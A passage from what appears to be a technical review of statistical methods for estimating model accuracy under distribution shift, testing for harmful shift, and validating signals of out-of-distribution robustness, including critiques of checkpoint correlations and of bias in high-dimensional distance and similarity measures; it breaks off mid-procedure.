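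The two-class example shows how these estimates can go wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose the classifier outputs the correct ID probabilities, so its average confidence on ID data equals its accuracy, 84.1%. When the data shift along the irrelevant coordinate, confidence and accuracy both stay at 84.1%, so confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy here, although distance was not. When the data shift by 1 along the first coordinate, average confidence rises to 85.9% while accuracy falls to 73.9%. Importance weighting with perfect weights would also give 85.9%. Both estimates are wrong because the shift moves the classes themselves, so an input just above zero now belongs more often to the lower class than to the upper one, the reverse of before. With swapped labels, both methods still give 84.1%.

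Recent methods try to use more of the available information. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw class scores (logits), because converting them into probabilities loses information, and learns reference points among the scores that help to predict accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator to estimate a model's performance from differences between training data and new data, including for models the evaluator has not seen. Like Deng and Zheng's line, such an evaluator depends on the next shift resembling the ones it learned from.

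*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for using evidence only from the model under evaluation, because the shift may bias that model's predictions. It adds a large general-purpose model as a guide. A second model can expose the first model's high-confidence mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) checks its estimates against true error rates. Its preferred method uses the class proportions in the training data as a reference, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate. This is close enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of five points. The method would probably do worse if the real class proportions moved far from those in training.

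### Tests for harm instead of difference

A company that monitors a deployed model usually wants to know whether the model's performance has dropped. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore treats a change in the data and a drop in performance as separate hypotheses, each with its own test.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for a loss of performance. With $R_S$ and $R_T$ as the expected loss on ID and OOD data, such as the error rate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ as the largest acceptable increase, the null hypothesis is

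$$H_0: R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} .$$

A shift that leaves accuracy alone or improves it therefore satisfies the null hypothesis, however far the representations move. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the tolerance and the acceptable probability $\delta$ of a false alarm.
2. Use labelled, held-out ID data to compute an upper confidence bound on $R_S$, with a $\delta/2$ chance of being too low.
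3. As labels for OOD inputs arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound on $R_T$. The chance that it is ever too high must be at most $\delta/2$.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound on $R_T$ exceeds the upper bound on $R_S$ by more than the tolerance.

If the null hypothesis is true, an alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. An ordinary confidence bound would not guarantee this, because it is valid for only one look at the data. Recomputing it after every batch makes an eventual false alarm far more likely than planned.

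Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the two classes from the example above, but with the upper class making up only 25% of the ID data. The best classifier for those proportions is right 87.3% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 91.3% if the upper class shrinks to 10% of the data, and drops to 83.3% if the upper class grows to 40%. The mean of the inputs moves by 0.3 in both cases, in opposite directions. If a drop of up to five points is tolerated, the shift becomes harmful only once the upper class passes about 44%.

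They also trained a network on MNIST digits and fed it corrupted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although this looks like the mildest corruption to a person. On CIFAR-10 images, they tested a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often.

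This test makes no assumption about how the data have changed. It requires a loss with a known maximum, such as an error rate, and true labels for OOD inputs. The labels can arrive late and cover only a sample of the inputs, but the sample should be random. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis only for patients the model flagged, the measured error could differ greatly from the overall error.

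When the data keep drifting, the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose a model works normally for 10,000 inputs and then loses 20 points of accuracy. The average loss passes a tolerance of five points only after about 3,300 more inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each time step to catch such changes, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method that detects greater harm sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a similar null hypothesis and supplements scarce labels with predicted ones.

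Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect harmful shift without OOD labels. Their method, the Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on a small set of new inputs. The classifiers can disagree easily only if the training data don't determine how a model should classify the new inputs. In that case, models that look equally good on ID data give conflicting answers on the new data, and there is no reason to trust any one of them.

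The threshold comes from running the same procedure 100 times on held-out ID inputs. The test raises an alarm when disagreement on the new inputs is higher than in 95% of those runs. A second version uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions and is usually more powerful. The table shows how often several tests detected two real shifts: CIFAR-10.1, and tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

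| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | New hospital, 10 images | New hospital, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy version | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Separate tests on class probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

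This is impressive sensitivity for so few images. The learned kernel's fall from 24% to 5% on CIFAR-10.1 is odd, since more data should help, and suggests that it was a poor baseline at these sizes. Both shifts were harmful, lowering the networks' accuracy by 10 and 12 points. The third shift tested, between heart patients in different countries, was also harmful.

But a test for harmful shifts should also not raise an alarm when a shift is harmless, and these experiments don't check that. Ginsberg and colleagues set the threshold using data with no shift, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to unshifted data and not to harmless shifts. They did show that a network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees was equally accurate at angles slightly outside that range, which is a harmless shift. Running the Detectron on digits at those outside angles would have been a useful negative control.

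Their definition of harm is also broader than a loss of accuracy. A shift counts as harmful if some set of models with good ID performance disagree more on OOD data than on ID data. In the two-class example, suppose the inputs again shift by 3 along the second coordinate. A classifier with a slightly tilted boundary, which adds 0.3 times the second coordinate to the first, still has 83.1% accuracy on ID data. It disagrees with the original classifier on about 6% of ID inputs and more than 20% of the shifted ones. The shift is therefore harmful by this definition, even though it does not reduce the original classifier's accuracy. A cautious user may still want to be warned, because the ID data alone give little reason to prefer the original boundary to the tilted one.

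The Detectron can also miss real harm. It assumes covariate shift, so it can't detect swapped labels. Ginsberg and colleagues note that it may also fail when the family of models is too simple for the task, because no model in the family can then fit the data differently. It also needs the labelled training data and enough computing power to train new classifiers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement between models, but criticizes shift detectors that need the training data after deployment.

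| Method | What a rejection supports | OOD labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test on a distance | The representations differ | None | Exchangeable inputs if nothing has changed |
| Detectron | Models that fit the ID data conflict on the new data | None | Covariate shift |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Error has risen by more than the tolerance | A random sample, possibly delayed | Bounded loss |

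Labels are often expensive, but a few hundred are enough to measure a large loss of accuracy. With 400 randomly chosen, labeled OOD inputs, a 95% confidence interval for an accuracy near 80% extends about four points either way, whatever kind of shift produced the data.

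## How can one test that a signal predicts robustness across models?

Someone choosing among networks, or among checkpoints of one network, would like a signal that ranks them without OOD labels. To test such a signal, a researcher must check whether networks with better values of the signal also have higher OOD accuracy.

The two signals that Hazratian and Zia propose are torsion, the graph measure mentioned earlier, and curvature. For each class, they link two ID images if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, and give closer pairs heavier links. If $W$ holds the weights of the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each image's total weight, the torsion is

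$$\tau = \log \det{}^{*}\left(I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $\det^*$ is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. Loops raise it. Three images linked in a triangle with equal weights have a torsion of log 2.25, or 0.81, while three in a chain have log 2, or 0.69. Curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked images, and is positive when the neighbourhoods lie closer together than the images themselves. Hazratian and Zia expected robust networks to have low torsion and high curvature.

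Across the checkpoints of their ResNet-18, torsion had a rank correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy ($p = 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$), and curvature had a rank correlation of +0.68 ($p = 0.00086$).

### Why checkpoints from one run are weak evidence

Many properties of a network change steadily in one direction during training, so any two of them will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose torsion has a correlation of −0.93 with the epoch (the number of passes through the training data) and OOD accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with the epoch. If torsion and OOD accuracy have no other connection, their correlation with each other is −0.93 × 0.95, or about −0.88.

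Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In 1926, Udny Yule found a correlation of 0.95 between the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate, because both had fallen over the same decades. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and the usual test at the 0.05 level found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs.

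The usual p-value assumes that every checkpoint supplies new information, but the network at epoch 60 is the network at epoch 50 with some further changes. If successive values of the two series have correlations $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, then $n$ checkpoints are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi_1\varphi_2}{1+\varphi_1\varphi_2}$$

independent ones. With 20 checkpoints and both correlations at 0.9, this is about two. The approximation is crude for such short series, but it shows how little a tiny p-value means here. A permutation test that shuffles the checkpoints has the same fault, because shuffling destroys the trends along with any real link.

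Hazratian and Zia's own results suggest that training time matters a great deal. On their CIFAR test, the checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy (89.75%) was the last one, from epoch 199. Selecting by torsion gave this checkpoint, but always using the last checkpoint would have given it too. Selecting by curvature gave epoch 60 (71.25%), and selecting by a score that combines the two measures gave epoch 160 (86.25%).

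Simpler quantities also correlated more strongly with OOD accuracy than torsion did. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the representation vectors and +0.93 for anisotropy, or how unevenly the vectors spread across directions. These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the geometric measures capture structure that norm-based measures miss. The comparison also omits the two most obvious alternative predictors, ID accuracy and the epoch number.

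A second test used Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images from a different collection. This test is more informative because the best checkpoint came early, at epoch 40, with 33.01% accuracy. Selecting by torsion gave 32.49%, and selecting by the combined score gave 32.46%. Both are within 0.6 percentage points of the best, but the comparison includes neither the last checkpoint nor a random one, so it's unclear how much worse those choices would have been.

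### How many checkpoints were there?

The paper and its appendix don't give the number of checkpoints, but a correlation $\rho$ and its p-value together imply one. The standard test converts $\rho$ into

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up the p-value in a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. Solving for $n$ gives 20 for all five correlations on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which is what one would get by saving a 200-epoch run every ten epochs. The main table is less consistent:

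| Measure | Rank correlation | Reported p-value | Implied number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | +0.68 | $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20 |
| Heat trace | +0.84 | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21 |
| Lifetime of clusters | −0.70 | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 22 |
| Anisotropy | +0.93 | $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 33 |
| Vector length | −0.91 | $7.8 \times 10^{-16}$ | 39 |
| Torsion | −0.88 | $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ | 45 |
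| CKA | +0.11 | 0.21 | 130 |

With 20 checkpoints, a correlation of −0.88 would have a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as Hazratian and Zia computing the slower measures on fewer checkpoints, pooling several runs or datasets for some rows, or copying a number wrongly. However many checkpoints they used, the p-values would be invalid because the checkpoints are not independent.

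Two other inconsistencies matter for reproducing the work. Torsion depends only on the ID images and the network, and Hazratian and Zia write that both tests used the same checkpoints, so torsion should select the same checkpoint in both. It selected epoch 199 in one test and epoch 20 in the other. The checkpoint selected by the combined score also changed, from epoch 160 to epoch 60. Separate runs or different samples of ID images could explain these differences.

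Some of the torsion values are also larger than the formula allows. The eigenvalues for a graph of $n$ images add up to at most $n$, so torsion can't exceed $n/e$. In the check of different settings, the heat trace, another summary of the same eigenvalues, is at most 252. This implies no more than 278 images per class, and so a maximum torsion of about 102. But the same check lists torsions of 499 with ten neighbours and 1,002 with fifteen. The code probably scales the matrix differently from the formula.

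### What the shuffling controls establish

Hazratian and Zia also ran controls, which many papers on representations lack. They shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, and rewired the graphs without changing how many links each image had. In each case, the correlations of torsion and curvature with OOD accuracy "collapse or invert". Rotating the representations, which preserves all distances, left the correlations largely intact.

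These controls show that the measures depend on which images of a class are neighbours, not just on the size of the graph or the number of links. But the controls don't show whether the measures track robustness or only training time. Neighbourhoods within classes form as training proceeds, so a measure that only tracked training progress through those neighbourhoods would pass the same controls.

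The inversions are also a reason for caution, because Hazratian and Zia predicted that shuffling would drive the correlations towards zero. A strong correlation with the opposite sign would mean that even the scrambled measure follows a trend over training.

They also found that the correlations grew steadily stronger from the mildest corruptions to the harshest, which they interpret as a sign that geometry matters most under severe shifts. But all five severities use the same checkpoints, so the five results are not independent confirmations. The trend may also arise because accuracy varies more between checkpoints under harsh corruption, which makes a correlation easier to see.

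### Sensitivity, specificity and a set of networks

Ding and colleagues developed a general way to test measures against behaviour. Their measures compare two networks rather than ID and OOD inputs, but the method applies here too. A good measure should have *sensitivity*, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specificity*, meaning that it does not respond to other changes.

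They began with two informal checks on BERT. For specificity, they compared copies trained from different random seeds, which should be similar. By one measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), the seventh layers of two copies differed more from each other than the seventh layer did from any other layer in the same copy. For sensitivity, they deleted a representation's principal components (its main directions of variation), starting with the smallest, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between seeds. The change measured by CKA exceeded this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a simple classifier's accuracy at judging sentence sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63%. With PWCCA, this happened at about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%.

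To replace intuition with a number, they then proposed four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some known way, such as the training seed or the layer.
2. Choose a reference $A$ from the set, usually the one with the highest accuracy $f$.
3. For every other representation $B$, compute the difference in accuracy, $|f(A) - f(B)|$, and the distance, $d(A,B)$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

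If a measure gives each network its own value, as torsion or an ID–OOD gap does, one can correlate that value directly with OOD accuracy, without a reference.

| What differs between the representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
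| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed (image networks) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The correlations are high when the set varies in something that changes accuracy drastically, such as layer depth, which has much the same effect here as training time does for checkpoints. When the networks are all fully trained and differ only in their seeds, which is closer to the choice a user faces, the correlations range from almost zero to about 0.57.

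HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. The 100 BERT networks all started from the same pretrained model and had similar ID accuracy, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ID sentences only, so the correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 show that ID representations can carry information about OOD behaviour. The distances can't yet be used to choose a network, because they are measured from the network with the best HANS accuracy, and finding that network requires OOD labels.

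For CIFAR-10-C, Ding and colleagues trained 100 small ResNets that differed only in seed. Averaged over layers, the Procrustes correlations for the 19 corruptions ranged from −0.225 for contrast to 0.171 for one type of noise. They suggest that OOD accuracy may vary too little between these networks for a distance to track it. With 100 independent runs, a test has about 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.28, so it should have detected a useful correlation of moderate size. For the same power, the true correlation must be 0.59 with 20 runs and 0.79 with ten, so a small study that finds nothing rules out very little.

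### Seeds shared between networks

Ding and colleagues used the HANS networks to test whether the three measures really differ. They drew 100 networks with replacement, chose the reference again, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this 2,000 times. In the deeper layers, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, which did significantly better than CKA.

They declined to do this for the first two benchmarks in the table. The 120 representations in the first come from only ten pretrained networks with twelve layers each, so they share randomness, and any p-value that assumes independence "would be invalid". Their appendix prints the software's p-values, with a warning that most are invalid for this reason.

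The antonym test uses 100 networks, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. If the pretraining seed accounts for half the variance in distance and half the variance in accuracy, and we ignore the shared fine-tuning seeds, the sampling variance of the correlation grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 3.25$. The 100 networks then estimate the correlation about as precisely as 31 independent networks would. A correlation of 0.243 would have a p-value of 0.015 with 100 independent networks, but about 0.19 with 31.

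Comparing all pairs of networks creates the same problem. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six tests for 24 similarity measures, covering networks for images, text and graphs. One test uses ten trained networks that differ only in random seed, and correlates the similarity of each pair with the pair's difference in accuracy on ordinary test data. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. The correlations marked as significant start at about 0.29, which is the threshold for 45 independent observations and therefore too low here.

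No measure has a significant positive correlation in all three examples that Klabunde and colleagues present in detail. CKA's correlation was 0.36 for an image network, 0.27 for a graph network and −0.06 for BERT. A Mantel test like Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's would be valid for these correlations because it shuffles the ten networks rather than the 45 pairs they form.

The benchmark also includes positive controls. In one, Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance, and trained five networks at each level. A good measure should rate networks trained at the same level as the most similar. CKA and Procrustes both scored 1.00 out of 1 for a ResNet-18, but only 0.38 and 0.43 for BERT. A measure that detects reliance on a shortcut in image networks may therefore miss it in language models, so researchers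 should run the control on the type of network they are studying.

### ID–OOD gaps across 12,000 networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran the largest direct test of ID–OOD gaps in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They used three image collections, each divided into several environments, such as photographs and sketches or digits rotated by different angles. They trained about 12,000 classifiers, each on some environments, and tested each on another. For each combination of environments, they drew 100 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and they analysed only the final state of each network. They computed the measures on one half of the OOD data and the error on the other half.

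This design avoids the problem of training time and keeps the shift fixed while the network varies. The table gives rank correlations with OOD error, averaged over the environments.

| Signal | Alone | With ID error, one formula for all shifts | With ID error, a separate formula for each shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy of predictions on OOD inputs | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
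| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Difference in means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| Classifier that separates ID from OOD (best version) | 0.151 | 0.36 | 0.753 |

On their own, the distances are far worse predictors than ID error, which requires no OOD data. The domain-adaptation bound did better only when it included $\beta$, which depends on the OOD labels. Without $\beta$, the correlation for one version of the bound fell from 0.496 to 0.136.

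The last two columns are the most informative. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each shift, adding the MMD to ID error raised the correlation from 0.712 to 0.829, so the MMD contains information about robustness that ID error lacks. But when they fitted one formula for every shift, adding the MMD lowered the correlation to 0.560. The right weight for the MMD evidently differs from shift to shift, and a user who faces a new shift without labels has no way to find it. Even the single formula was fitted to data that such a user lacks, from networks tested on the same shifts.

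A measure can also do well on average but fail on some collections. A measure of how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input had an overall correlation of 0.42, but the correlation was about 0.83 on rotated digits and roughly zero on the other two collections. The appendix to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* lists about 40 candidate measures and flips the sign of any that correlates negatively with OOD error. Because the signs were chosen using the same data as the correlations, the smallest correlations listed, such as 0.05, are probably too high.

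### Adjusting for ID accuracy

Across many benchmarks, networks with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Any signal that tracks general quality will therefore seem to predict robustness. The partial correlation measures what remains after adjusting for ID accuracy. With $g$ for the signal, $y$ for OOD accuracy and $a$ for ID accuracy,

$$r_{gy\cdot a} = \frac{r_{gy} - r_{ga}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ga}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}}.$$

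Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.70 with OOD accuracy and 0.80 with ID accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.85. The partial correlation between the signal and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, is only 0.06, so the signal adds almost nothing to what ID accuracy already predicts about OOD accuracy.

To test a signal, one can fit a line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy across networks, then check whether the signal predicts which networks lie above it. This is safer than predicting the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, which is not a substitute because the drop can itself depend on ID accuracy. If each extra point of ID accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points of OOD accuracy, networks with higher ID accuracy have smaller drops, so a signal that only tracks ID accuracy will also predict the drop.

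Two recent papers dispute what accuracy on the line means. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can result from averaging over very different OOD examples. On some coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a standard OOD set, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025, with a 2026 version) argues that many benchmarks don't contain the shifts they are supposed to test, because ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation on a benchmark that penalises networks for relying on misleading cues.

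Both criticisms make adjustment more important, because a signal might look good only on benchmarks where ID accuracy would have been a good enough predictor. They are also a reason to test signals on shifts, or on parts of an OOD set, where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly. HANS is one example, since the 100 networks tested on it had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of regularisation, three seeds and two training algorithms. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To measure OOD performance, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of images from other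 classes, such as those in CIFAR-100.

ID accuracy predicted performance on new classes weakly and inconsistently. Two geometric properties of the ID classes predicted it better across architectures: their effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies that matter for classification, and a related quantity called utility. Networks that compressed their classes too much did worse on new classes. On CIFAR-10-C, where the classes stay the same but the images are corrupted, ID accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern did not hold. The CIFAR-10-C result is more relevant here because robustness concerns accuracy on the original task.

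### Choosing what to shuffle and resample

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | Unit of replication | What to shuffle or resample |
|---|---|---|
| The signal finds good checkpoints within a run | Run | Each run's whole series of checkpoints |
| The signal ranks networks that differ only in seed | Run | One value per run |
| The signal ranks training methods | Method | Methods, keeping all seeds of a method together |
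| The signal works on new kinds of shift | Shift | Whole OOD sets |

For most purposes, each independent run should contribute one network, saved at a point fixed in advance, such as the final step, which Vedantam and colleagues used. A permutation test then shuffles the OOD accuracies among the runs. To adjust for ID accuracy, it can shuffle only among runs with nearly the same ID accuracy. When testing a claim about learning rates and regularisation on Chou and colleagues' networks, the shuffle should keep the three seeds of each setting together, which leaves 16 units instead of 48 for each architecture and training algorithm.

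Checkpoints are still usable if there are several runs. Suppose Hazratian and Zia trained five networks with different seeds and saved each at the same epochs. They could compute the correlation between torsion and accuracy within each run and average the five. They could then pair the torsion values from each run with the accuracies from another, epoch by epoch, and compute the average again. If run 1's torsion predicts run 2's accuracy as well as it predicts run 1's, the correlation reflects the usual course of training and nothing specific to either network. There are 120 ways to match the five torsion series with the five accuracy series, so the p-value can be as small as 1/120, or 1/24 with four runs.

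If the signal is meant for choosing checkpoints, a more direct test compares the OOD accuracy of the checkpoint it selects with that of the checkpoint with the highest ID validation accuracy. Each run gives one comparison. A two-sided test that counts only wins and losses needs at least six runs to reach the 0.05 level, and with exactly six, the signal's checkpoint must win all of them.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the correlation, or for the difference between two signals' correlations. It should resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints, layers and OOD results together. With few runs, the interval will usually be too narrow. When the signal is a distance between pairs of networks, resampling draws some networks more than once. A network paired with its own copy has zero distance and zero difference in accuracy, which pushes the correlation up, so it's best to leave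 such pairs out.

### New shifts and new families of networks

A signal can pass all these tests and still work only on the shifts and networks used to develop it. Researchers need to fix the measure, its direction and any formula in advance, then apply them to shifts and types of network not used in development. They should also compare the results with those of signals that take less compute, such as ID accuracy and how often different networks agree on unlabelled OOD inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations for agreement of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, which would be hard for any geometric measure to match.

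The models tested should also differ in training method. Vedantam and colleagues trained another 3,000 networks with Deep CORAL, a method that makes the representations of different training environments match in mean and covariance. Most of their measures predicted OOD error about as well as before, but the two kinds of MMD and the measure of sensitivity to the input were inconsistent. Such inconsistency is a particular risk for ID–OOD gaps, because many methods for improving robustness work by shrinking a distance of this kind.

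Chou and colleagues tested their signals on networks they had not trained. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of weights for many ImageNet architectures, and the newer set always has higher ID accuracy. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other image collections. Both signals were higher for the same set in 14 architectures, which gave 126 predictions, and 92 of them (73%) were right. They report that choosing by ID accuracy was right 37% of the time.

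The 126 predictions are far from independent, since each architecture supplies nine of them and eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a family of closely related designs. For 12 of the 14 architectures, the predictions were correct on most of the nine collections. A sign test across architectures gives a p-value of 0.013, but it still treats the RegNets as independent.

The choice of baseline matters more. The signals selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always selecting the older weights would have given 85 correct predictions. The geometric signals gave seven more than that, and the whole gain came from WideResNet, the only architecture for which they selected the newer weights.

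## How do dimension and the search over layers create false signals?

Even two random halves of one test set lie some distance apart. This false distance grows with the width of the layer and can become very large, which can make a wide network look less robust than a narrow one.

Two samples of 1,000 inputs from the same 2,048-dimensional standard normal distribution will have different means. In each coordinate, a sample mean has a variance of 1/1,000, so the squared difference between the two means averages 2/1,000. Summed over 2,048 coordinates, that is about 4.1. The error is much larger for the Fréchet distance, which also compares two covariance matrices, each with about two million separate entries to estimate. With $n$ inputs on each side and $d \le n$ dimensions, errors in the covariances add about $d^2/2n$ to the squared distance.

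| Dimensions | Squared distance between means | Squared Fréchet distance | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 130 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 4.1 | 1,800 | 0 |

The raw Fréchet distance is about 14 times as large for the 2,048-unit layer as for the 512-unit layer, although neither layer has a real gap. A permutation test is still valid, because the shuffled distances have the same bias as the observed one. The bias is a problem when someone interprets a raw distance or compares it between networks.

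Real layers are less extreme than this example because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions, but the bias can still matter at the sample sizes people use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for normal data the bias can be of order $d^2/n$, even if one of the two distributions is known exactly. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 dimensions and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5 and the average estimate was 37.9. The standard deviation between repeated trials was only 0.014, so error bars from repeated sampling would not have revealed the bias.

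A test of seven image generators used a standard network's representations of the images. The usual estimate of distance differed from a corrected reference value by 3.59 on average with 10,000 images, and by 0.63 with 50,000.

A comparison between networks can be unfair even when every network gets the same number of inputs. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) points out that the bias depends on the model being evaluated, so one model can score better than another just because its bias is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the estimated Fréchet distance usually ranks two distributions in the wrong order.

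For the distance between means, one can subtract the expected error exactly, and the unbiased MMD estimate described earlier does the same for kernels. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that the Fréchet distance has no unbiased estimator, so no such correction exists for it. Chong and Forsyth instead estimate the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. For example, if the true distance is 5 and the bias is $30{,}000/n$, the estimate is 8 with 10,000 inputs and 6.5 with 20,000. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first gives 5.

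Straight-line extrapolation works if the bias is close to proportional to $1/n$. In the simulation with 5,000 dimensions it was not, and the extrapolation gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. A new estimator from Chen and colleagues gave 4.9, but it needs plenty of data. On the image generators, it was the most accurate method with 50,000 images and by far the worst with 10,000, when its average error was 102.

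A simpler precaution is to split held-out ID inputs into two groups, the same sizes as the ID and OOD samples, and measure the distance between them in each network. Subtracting this baseline from the network's ID–OOD distance removes most of the bias, though not all of it for the Fréchet distance, whose bias also depends on the OOD covariance.

### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a related problem in comparisons between networks. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence was that more capable models had higher similarity scores. But those models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties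 raise the scores by chance.

The effect of width is easiest to see in CKA, written here as a similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Gröger and colleagues show that two independent representations have an expected CKA of order $d/n$, rather than near zero, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. For standard normal data with $d$ dimensions in both networks, the expected value is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.20 for networks with 256 units and 0.80 for those with 4,096.

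This happens because random vectors in a very wide layer are nearly all at right angles. Every pair of inputs then looks about equally dissimilar in both networks, which CKA scores as agreement. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 no matter how weak the true relationship is. Their simulations showed no such drift for representational similarity analysis, which correlates the rankings of pairwise distances.

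A measure based on shared neighbours provides a contrast to CKA. For each input, it computes the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours in one network that are also among the $k$ nearest in the other. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in the first list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being in the second, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

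Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they usually compute the similarity of every layer in one model with every layer in the other and report the highest value. Among $M$ layer pairs with no true similarity, the expected maximum can exceed the average by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For independent, normally distributed scores, the maximum is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for two 12-layer models (144 pairs) and 3.2 for two 32-layer models (1,024 pairs). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of finding a high score.

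### Calibrating the score that gets reported

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with one permutation procedure. Applied to a set of images and their captions, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
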